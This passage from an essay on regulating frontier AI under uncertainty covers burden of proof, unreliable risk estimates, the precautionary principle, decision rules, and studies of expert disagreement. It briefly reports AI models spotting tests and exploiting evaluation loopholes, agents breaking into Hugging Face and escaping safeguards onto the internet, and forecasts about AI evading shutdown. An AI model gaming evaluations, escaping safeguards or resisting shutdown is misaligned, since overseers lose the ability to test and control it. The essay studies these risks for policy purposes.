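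The two sides now agree on most of this. When Bommasani and his colleagues restated their position in July 2025, they too acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor harms and protect independent researchers. They still emphasise marginal risk, and they are warier of rules that apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds as the best measure available until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

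The agreement doesn't extend to a training pause or a ban on superintelligence, because those are substantive restrictions. Casper and colleagues treat weak evidence as a reason to act only when the action is a process rule, so advocates of a pause can't rely on their argument. David Krueger, who co-wrote their paper, now wants an indefinite moratorium. These views don't contradict each other, because he and his co-authors never said that weak evidence was a decisive objection, and there have been some alarming incidents since February 2025. But to get from one view to the other, he must also argue either that the evidence has become strong enough or that a pause needs less of it than his opponents suppose.

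### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

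The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. A government that waited for such a trial before regulating each model would always be deciding about last year's models. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds, so a government might then wait for a larger one, and those results would be out of date too.

Waiting may not produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. If that continues, next year's tests may be less informative than this year's.

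Acting early also has drawbacks. A law based on a poor measure of danger may stay in force for years after everyone knows the measure is poor, because companies have adapted to it and legislators have moved on. This is a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a rule that expires after a year unless Congress renews it. Waiting makes most sense when a particular piece of evidence is likely to arrive soon and could change the decision, but a government that can't say what it is waiting for has in practice decided not to act.

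Bengio and colleagues give an account of what is known and make no specific policy recommendations. Bommasani and Casper both helped write it, although they disagree about how much evidence a rule requires.

### Who loses when nobody knows?

The side with the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and it loses if there isn't enough. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted because nobody had been able to show that the models were safe, without waiting for evidence that they were dangerous.

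Suppose one regulator restricts models only if a trial shows that they help novices, and another restricts them unless a trial rules out a doubling of novices' success. Given the results of the biology trial, the first would allow the mid-2025 models and the second would restrict them. They could accept the same results and still reach opposite decisions, because the first puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions and the second puts it on those who oppose them.

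Companies could accept the burden fairly easily in this case, because a filter that refuses questions about viruses has little effect on people who want help with other things, such as tax returns. If they had to stop training whenever they could not rule out a catastrophe, they would probably never train anything, because even large risks are hard to rule out. *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed. If the chance of disaster had been 28% on each flight, nine successes in a row would still have happened about one time in twenty, so by the usual 95% standard those flights could not exclude a risk that high. Excluding a risk of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 successful flights, and nobody can run that many trials with superintelligences.

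A rule that developers must prove a catastrophe impossible would ban frontier development whatever the facts were, because no one could supply that proof. If critics instead had to prove that a catastrophe would happen, development would be allowed, because the only conclusive proof would be the catastrophe itself. Anyone who proposes to put the burden of proof on one side should say what evidence would meet that burden.

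Developers have the models and the records, which is a practical reason to make them supply more of the evidence. But their incentives depend on what happens when they supply none. If a company may continue as long as nobody has found a danger, it has a reason not to look. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help somebody sue them. If the company has to stop unless it can show that a model meets a stated standard, it has a reason to look, but mainly for reassuring results, which is an argument for having somebody else run the tests.

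Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey that Scher cited, gave a more general reason for making developers bear the burden of proof. In November 2026 she claimed that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much. If she is right, b in the formula is much larger than a, and officials should act on a small probability of danger.

Grace's claim seems right for a 60-day wait, since an unnecessary one would waste about 60 days at most. It is harder to defend for a permanent ban. On the figures in Bostrom's simplest model, a needless ban would be 34 times as bad as a missed danger (1,360 lost years of life per person against 40), though counting future generations could reverse that. Whether the claim holds for a permanent ban therefore depends partly on whose lives are counted.

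Other people fear the opposite mistake of regulating too hastily. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott quotes the AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni, who says he is "terrified" of what democracies do when, out of fear, they regulate something they don't understand. He also worries that politicians will use the issue to win elections and enrich themselves. These concerns are a good reason to draft laws carefully, but Etzioni doesn't estimate how much harm such regulation would do. He also agreed with Max Tegmark, whom Schlott interviewed alongside him, that AI should be regulated.

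Declaring one policy the default does not remove the need to compare the two mistakes, because neither delay nor acceleration is neutral. During a pause, some people may die of illnesses that AI would have cured, and while development continues, everyone is exposed to whatever risk it carries. Some advocates of restriction nevertheless choose a default by saying that nobody should build a dangerous technology until its makers have shown it to be safe, which is one version of the precautionary principle, and some opponents do so by saying that nobody should interfere with a business until somebody has shown it to be harmful.

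Leaving things as they are is an unclear default, because companies now release a more capable model every few months. It could mean keeping the models we have, which would require a pause, or letting the companies carry on, which would soon give us very different models. Courts presume innocence because people think imprisoning the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty. A presumption for or against frontier AI also needs a judgment about which mistake is worse.

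## Deciding when the probabilities are unreliable

Officials can't judge which mistake is worse without at least a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can give them one. They ask how we would react if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. We would want to see their evidence, and they think we should demand the same of anyone who estimates the chance that AI will kill everyone.

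### Why the estimates may be worthless

An insurer estimates a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, known as a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

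A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much shakier than any in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether we could control such an AI.

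That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, but even a good record on ordinary events can hide large errors about rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Yet under a standard scoring rule, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would score higher.

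They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go into AI research. One popular scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who rules out something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to lean towards the higher figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such numbers. They also openly rely on the value premise that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Without that premise, the unreliability of the numbers would be just as good a reason to distrust anyone who says the risk is low.

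### Does declining to act need an estimate too?

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. A reader commented that it is hard to see how anyone could know this if the probabilities are unknowable. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus similarly writes that the two must have their own model of what AI will do, and asks how much they think restriction would raise the risk.

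The same article defends forecasts of events that have no close precedent. Metaculus's users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were more useful than the punditry, but this is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are reliable, because Metaculus's users could watch the troops gathering and found out within weeks whether they were right.

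We can also use the estimates while accepting that they are poor. *X-Risk Agnosticism* argues that someone who doesn't know which model of the future to believe should avoid extreme figures, and that anything from about 0.1% to 5% is reasonable for the probability of a global existential catastrophe this century. It describes these as "basically made-up numbers". If we accept the range anyway, the only proposals left undecided are those with a decision threshold inside it, such as 3.3%.

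Narayanan and Kapoor would say the range deserves no trust. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, gives them some support. Extrapolating from the number of people AI has killed so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would cover only the AI we already have. The incidents of 2026 have improved the evidence a little since both pieces appeared, because we now know that a swarm of agents can attack targets nobody chose, but they don't give us a reference class for extinction.

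Another of the essay's readers argued that even accurate forecasts of AI risk would lack a natural baseline. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance of being killed if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them, so a forecaster who says 10% may be assuming a great deal of safety work or very little. A government also needs to know how much a restriction would change the figure, which is the effectiveness premise again.

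### Policies for more than one future

In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest how governments could act without settling the probabilities. They contrast a future in which AI spreads gradually and stays under human control, as electricity did, with one in which it becomes an uncontrollable superintelligence. They argue that a compromise between policies for the two won't work, because a defence against one danger can make the other worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes it easier to monitor but gives those few too much power, while releasing models openly has the opposite effects.

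They therefore want "robust" policies, which would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. Early-warning systems and research on risks qualify, as do several of the process rules Casper and colleagues proposed.

This advice is sensible, but like those process rules it doesn't settle the dispute about a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor also depart from it when they call for governments to promote open models cautiously, which they admit might make a superintelligence harder to control. Open models fail the test of robustness just as a training ban does, so anyone who prefers them must be relying on an estimate that the probability of superintelligence is fairly low.

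*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that limiting what companies release can gain a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. It says governments should put the time and money into resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and defending hospitals and power grids against hackers. It sets a higher bar for any intervention that acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government.

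All three descriptions fit an emergency order against a model that criminals might misuse. A training pause that Congress passed to prevent a loss of control would also act on anticipated harm, but it would go through the normal process and burden the companies whose own systems were the danger. Resilience also works better against criminals who use AI than against an AI that nobody can stop.

### A lower and an upper figure

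In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes that experts give two figures to show their ignorance. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

Suppose you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If someone insisted on a single probability, you might say 1/3, since a third of the sides you have seen have stars, but they would not learn from this that you had never seen half of the die.

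Lohn then works through a case with two AI experts. One is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't be one, while the other's figures are 20% and 80%. An analyst who considers each expert only 30% reliable keeps 30% of each figure and counts the remaining 70% as ignorance.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.045 | 0.255 | 0.7 |
| Expert B | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
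| Combined | 0.078 | 0.419 | 0.503 |

To combine them, the analyst multiplies each of A's figures by each of B's. The cases where both experts point to catastrophe (0.0027) and those where one does and the other doesn't know (0.0315 and 0.042) add up to 0.0762. In another 0.0261 of cases, the experts contradict each other. Dempster's rule, a standard method, discards those cases and divides the rest by 0.9739 so that the total is one again. Belief in catastrophe is then about 8%. Plausibility, which is one minus the belief that there will be no catastrophe (0.419), is about 58%.

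Suppose we treat 8% and 58% as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities. Both are above 3.3%, so a restriction with that threshold is justified whichever we use. But a restriction with a 33% threshold is justified at 58% and not at 8%, and the evidence does not settle which figure to act on.

Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on the probability, especially when experts contradict each other a lot. These two experts hardly contradict each other. Dempster's rule also assumes that their evidence is independent. If they had merely read the same articles, another method would give a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 75%, which are still on either side of 33%.

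The answer depends much more on the analyst's guess about the experts' reliability. The interval would shrink to a single figure of 4.2% if she trusted both experts completely, and would run from 0 to 100% if she trusted neither. Narayanan and Kapoor are close to this second position. An interval that wide contains every possible threshold, so complete distrust of the forecasters doesn't favour carrying on over stopping.

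Separating the two figures can also show what people disagree about. A forecaster who says 0.1% and another who says 25% might both have a Belief in catastrophe of 0.05%, if the first thought she had a lot of evidence against catastrophe and the second thought he had almost none. They would then learn more by discussing the evidence against catastrophe than the evidence for it. Lohn acknowledges, though, that these figures are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

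### Three rules for the same evidence

A more severe restriction could be a ban that would certainly prevent the catastrophe but give up benefits worth 55, on a scale where the catastrophe loses 100. The ban's threshold is 55%, which is also inside the interval from 8% to 58%.

| | Loss if AI is dangerous | Loss if AI is safe | Average loss at 8% | Average loss at 58% | Worst loss | Largest regret |
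|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 8 | 58 | 100 | 45 |
| Restrict | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Someone who follows *expected value* chooses the option with the smaller average loss. At 8% that option is to continue, and at 58% it is to restrict, though only by a narrow margin.

Someone who follows *maximin* chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst case is 100 if development continues and 55 under the ban, so she chooses the ban.

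Under *minimax regret*, the government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. If it lets development continue and AI is dangerous, it loses 100 when it could have lost 55, a regret of 45. If it bans AI that was safe, it loses 55 when it could have lost nothing, a regret of 55. The government therefore lets development continue.

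All three people have read the same reports and accept the same losses. They disagree about how cautious to be when they don't know the odds, and no further study of AI models could show which of them is right. So when the range of plausible probabilities includes the threshold for restricting development, the choice of decision rule is part of the value premise.

Some decision rules are still better than others. Maximin assumes the worst, so someone who used it here would accept a ban that gave up 99 to avoid losing 100, even if the danger were remote. By the same reasoning, she would never cross a road to get a free lunch, because she might be run over. Minimax regret seems more moderate, but with two options and two possible states of the world, it always gives the same answer as assuming even odds. It therefore favours the restriction with a 33% threshold and opposes the one with a 55%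 threshold. It is odd that a rule meant for people who know nothing about the probabilities should give such definite policy advice.

A compromise is to act on a weighted average of the lower and upper figures. We would have to put about 94% of the weight on the upper figure to support the ban, but just over half to support a restriction with a 33% threshold. The weight we choose reflects how cautious we are, and reasonable people can choose differently.

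*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) asks what kind of caution could justify such rules. Some people dislike unknown odds, and would rather bet on an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black than on one with an unknown mixture. Others give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds exactly. The paper argues that the second attitude is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If that's right, better forecasts would not remove the case for caution. Someone who objected to AI only because the odds were unknown should drop the objection on learning that the risk was exactly 10%, but someone who gives extra weight to disaster could still object.

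### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Few people object to this form, but it does not require any particular action. Under the strong form, uncertainty is itself a reason to take precautions when an activity might cause serious harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies the principle to AI, noting that it has spread from environmental law to public health and to dangerous technologies generally.

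Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, report a common complaint that current versions are too vague to guide decisions. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the principle precise by saying when it is reasonable to use maximin. He took most of his conditions from John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
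2. People care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The alternatives could turn out unacceptably badly.
4. The feared outcomes are realistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor would have to say that frontier AI meets maximin's condition that the probabilities are unreliable. This is awkward for them because they oppose restriction, and the condition is part of a case for it. Forecasters who stand by their figures could reject maximin by arguing that they know roughly what the odds are.

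The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about further gains. A healthy person who likes the world as it is may care little about what AI could add, but someone with motor neurone disease cares a great deal. The condition also assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum. A restriction that removes 30% of the risk doesn't guarantee one, because the catastrophe might still happen after people had given up the benefits. Under a strict application of maximin, a government should then let development continue, since catastrophe after a wasted restriction is slightly worse than catastrophe alone.

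Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be unacceptable, so continuing development meets the condition about bad alternatives. But someone who fears that enforcing a ban would lead to permanent tyranny thinks restriction meets it too, and maximin can't decide between two options that both have an intolerable worst case.

Evidence helps most with the condition about realism. The break-in at Hugging Face made it much harder to call a loss of control over a swarm of agents unrealistic. Extinction is less clearly realistic, and *AI as Normal Technology* still classes catastrophic misalignment of a future AI as a "speculative" risk. Gardiner's condition doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to count a fear as realistic. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) finds the same difficulty in debates about whether AI systems can suffer, where we can't confidently apply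 a precautionary threshold if we can't tell which side of it a system is on.

So frontier AI clearly meets Gardiner's conditions only for people who want little from it and trust the restriction to work. Some philosophers also doubt that the conditions capture what precaution is. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few practices from navigation match our intuitions better, and that it makes little sense to rank versions of the precautionary principle from weak to strong.

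### Does the strong form forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralysing. Regulation creates risks as well as removing them, so if we must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, we can be forbidden both to regulate and not to regulate. Applied to AI, the principle forbids training a frontier model, because that might cause a catastrophe, but it also forbids restricting AI, because that might lead to the deaths of millions of patients or let a dictatorship take the lead.

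The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in 2015 that the principle needs a two-part rule of proportionality. A precaution must be *consistent*, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it must not also condemn it. It must also be *efficient*, meaning that it has the fewest bad side effects of the consistent precautions. The paralysis Sunstein describes arises because he counts any conceivable harm. If we say how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, some options will usually pass.

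An advocate of restriction could oppose unrestricted development on the principle "if there is a credible way that an activity could cause an existential catastrophe, prevent it". This principle seems to allow a 60-day wait, because it is hard to think of a credible way that waiting 60 days could destroy civilisation. But Belrose thinks that enforcing a permanent worldwide ban could well end in lasting tyranny, and if her fear is credible, the principle rules out that ban too. If the advocate demands stronger evidence in order to exclude the risk of tyranny, the risk of extinction by AI may not meet the new standard either.

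Steel rebuts the claim that the precautionary principle must forbid everything, but this leaves open which version of the principle we should use. A ban would be easier to justify under a version that counted only extinction than under one that also counted a million deaths from delayed cures.

### What waiting can buy

When a mistake would be permanent and we expect to learn more soon, it can be worth keeping our options open even if acting now looks slightly better. Economists have applied this argument since the 1970s to decisions such as whether to flood a valley for a dam. If the government waits, it can still build the dam the next year, whereas it can't restore the valley after flooding it.

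Suppose the losses are the same as before and the chance of catastrophe is one in three. Continuing loses 33 on average and a ban loses 55, so a government that had to choose today should continue. If it could first find out whether AI was dangerous, it would ban AI only if it was. It would then lose 55 a third of the time, or about 18 on average, so finding out is worth 15.

Suppose a temporary restriction costs 1 and has a 60% chance of producing the answer. It is then worth 8 (60% of 15, minus 1). If development continued, researchers might be just as likely to find the answer without that cost, but a dangerous AI might cause the catastrophe first. If the chance of that is 10%, continuing is worth 8.1 (90% of 9), so the two options are almost equal. If the chance is 30%, continuing is worth only 6.3 and the restriction is better. But if researchers learn little without newer models to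 study, and the restriction has only a 20% chance of producing the answer, the restriction is worth 2 and the government should let development continue.

As in Bostrom's models, much depends on how quickly safety research progresses during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1%, and to delay no advance by more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to beating the best human experts at almost all mental work, which takes about 18 months at full speed. A pause stops the risk from training stronger models, but the risk from running the present ones continues.

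In Gan's scenario, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as is acceptable without protection, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If every chip were used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. He took the scenario's figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he stresses that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan's model is most useful for showing what an advocate of a short pause has to believe.

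The economist Joshua Gans argues for learning by doing. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit them. He also wants society to make it easier to stop using AI if the side effects are bad. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. In their model, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the damage grows in proportion to its productivity.

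These are good arguments about using AI in banks or schools, where a bad experiment harms some customers or pupils and the bank or school can then stop. They are weaker when applied to training a system that might escape its developers' control, because the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

*Radical Optionality* argues that governments should prepare to intervene before anyone knows what intervention will be needed. It assumes that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that governments need years to build the institutions to oversee it. It concludes that waiting has dangers of its own. A government could prepare without pausing AI development, for instance by registering chips and training inspectors now so that it could enforce a pause later.

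Irreversibility doesn't automatically favour restriction, because deaths during a pause are permanent too, and a rival who takes the lead may keep it. An advocate of a temporary restriction has to assume that researchers will learn something important while it lasts, that rivals won't take the lead in that time, and that the restriction will end if the findings are reassuring. An opponent who wants to learn by continuing development has to assume that the first serious failures will be small enough to survive and clear enough to recognise, and that governments will still be able to stop development when they see those failures.

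## What the two sides disagree about

People who argue about frontier AI may disagree about what will happen or about what they want to happen. If they disagree mainly about what will happen, better evidence should help resolve the dispute. One group of researchers looked for the source of the disagreement by having opponents debate each other for two months, and another by analyzing eight years of podcast interviews.

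### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025. The two estimates used earlier, 0.12% and 20%, come from this study.

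The Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. They debated on an online forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the opponent's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

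The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall came from outside events rather than the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they had done so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A minister who cited the 20% as a reason to regulate would therefore be relying partly on estimates that already allowed for some regulation.

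The two groups trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted theories with many steps. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement, because when the organisers asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers mostly matched what the other side had said for itself.

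The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general. It is more informative that the gap didn't close, because few people in a dispute will ever spend 80 hours on the other side's case.

The study also defined catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or an economy or population that stayed below a very low level for a million years. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. A future in which AI ruled over healthy, well-fed people would not count as a catastrophe, although Altman and Brockman's argument about human control is meant to prevent such a future.

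### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view. They and the organisers thought of about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. For each of these, they estimated the chance of catastrophe if the event in question happened by 2030, and the researchers calculated the chance their answers implied if it did not. The table gives three examples.

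| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Worried group, if it happens | Worried group, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.78% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0.10% | 0.10% | 6% | 32.39% |
| Governments enforce an international pause of at least six months | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | 21.75% |

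One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do all three things "in the wild".

Rosenberg and colleagues compare a sceptic, Blake, who puts the risk at 0.2%, with a worried participant, Yael, who puts it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). If METR finds the abilities, Blake will go up to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which widens the gap. If it doesn't, Yael will fall to 19.4% and Blake will barely move. The second outcome is more likely, so on average the answer should bring them about one percentage point closer, roughly 5% of the gap. Most of the expected agreement comes from worried people lowering their estimates if nothing happens.

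The events of 2026 do not clearly answer the question. An agent can break into Hugging Face, or get past OpenAI's safeguards and onto the internet, and still be unable to copy itself, obtain its own computers and keep running while its developers try to switch it off. A sceptic whom the report calls James also said in advance that a "yes" might mean only that a model could barely do these things, so the two sides could keep arguing even after METR had found that a model could do them.

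Much of the progress that has impressed people since 2023 is of a kind that the sceptics had said would barely change their estimates of the risk. Frontier models now write their own internal code, but the median sceptic gave the same estimate whether or not AI reached the study's coding milestone. AI solving new mathematical problems would have raised that estimate only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The row about alignment researchers shows how much each group relied on its own experts. The most informative question for the worried group was whether those researchers would change their minds, and for the sceptics it was whether superforecasters would. This may be reasonable, because if someone whose judgment you trust changes her mind, she has probably learned something. But it also means a finding could convince one side's experts and leave the other side unmoved.

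The row about a pause suggests that the groups also disagree about the effectiveness premise. Learning of a pause would cut the worried group's estimate by more than half and the sceptics' by only a tenth. A world that managed to enforce a pause would probably be more careful in other ways, so these figures don't measure the effect of the pause itself, and they are guesses made in ten minutes. But if the difference is real, persuading sceptics that the risk is higher would not be enough to persuade them that a pause would remove much of it.

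### Sooner or later

The groups were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause at least one of them at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%.

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
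|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

A large part of the dispute is about timing. Both the worried group and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

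Someone who expects the danger in the 24th century has less reason to stop training runs now, because safety researchers will have centuries to work anyway. A distant date also makes the choice of discount rate more important. At 3% a year, a loss 300 years from now counts for about one seven-thousandth of the same loss today. Two sceptics with identical forecasts could therefore disagree about whether to do anything at all if one discounted the future and the other did not.

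One sceptic wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both were far too high. These figures are close to the two groups' medians for that outcome, 1% and 32%. The remark makes sense if a risk below 1% is enough to justify the response, but the sceptic didn't specify the response or its downsides. Many people on both sides might agree that either probability justifies a 60-day wait, but someone who shared the values in Bostrom's simplest model would think both too low to justify a permanent ban.

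### Taking podcasts apart

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied people who had mostly never debated each other. They collected nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The episodes are interviews with scientists, entrepreneurs and others, often two or three hours long.

Two language models independently broke each guest's argument about AI into a conclusion and its premises, and a third compared their answers with the source and produced a final version. The models sorted the premises into five kinds: facts about the past or present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and value judgments. They also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left out.

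Koçak and colleagues paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. They asked the models whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions, and the models answered no for 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. The models then looked for the "root" disagreements in each pair, meaning those that would not disappear if the speakers resolved some other disagreement first.

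Two people might disagree about whether a comet will hit the Earth because they disagree about its speed. Agreeing on the speed would end their disagreement about the collision, so only the speed is a root disagreement.

| Kind of disagreement about existential risk | Share of roots | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
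| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Speakers talked a lot about present facts but seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed far more about what will happen and why. The rest of their disagreements were about definitions.

The disagreement between Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go, and thinks good AIs could be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and says nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe.

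People argued differently about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute such figures, but he preferred human contact and disliked the idea of replacing it. In this debate, evaluations made up 33.4% of disagreements and 25.6% of premises. The difference could be due to chance, because there were only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions to compare, but the contrast with existential risk is still large.

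### Do values hardly matter?

Koçak and her colleagues conclude that disputes about existential risk are mainly about causes and forecasts, and they cite the adversarial collaboration as support. Together, the two studies are good evidence that people who disagree about the size of the risk aren't really having a moral disagreement. They are much weaker evidence that values hardly matter to disagreements about restriction, because neither study covered whether anyone should restrict AI.

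Suppose two doctors disagree about whether an old man's tumour is malignant. They will argue about the biopsy and say little about values. If they then discuss whether to operate, they will have to consider how he feels about spending his last year in hospital. Someone who had read a transcript of only the first discussion might wrongly conclude that the doctors had no differences over values.

The podcast study contains a case like the second discussion. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect automation to eliminate jobs. Dalio concludes that society must treat this as an emergency and make a plan, while Altman concludes that the change is no cause for concern. Both conclusions are about what to do, and two of the four root disagreements between them are evaluative. One pair can't establish a general rule, but this is what we should expect if values affect people's views mainly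 when they turn from predicting to deciding.

Speakers also left many of their values unstated. The models had to supply 42.5% of the evaluative premises, against fewer than 10% of the factual ones. Koçak and colleagues answer that these premises still entered the analysis, so a clash between them could still count. This is partly right, since a model can infer that someone who fears extinction thinks extinction is bad. But it can't infer how many years of delayed cures he would accept to avoid a 2% risk of extinction, because an argument that the risk is large doesn't depend on that number.

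They also answer that participants had every opportunity to reveal unstated values during the adversarial collaboration. But the participants spent those eight weeks estimating probabilities. A sceptic and a worried participant could have disagreed completely about mass surveillance or the interests of future generations without either disagreement affecting their forecasts.

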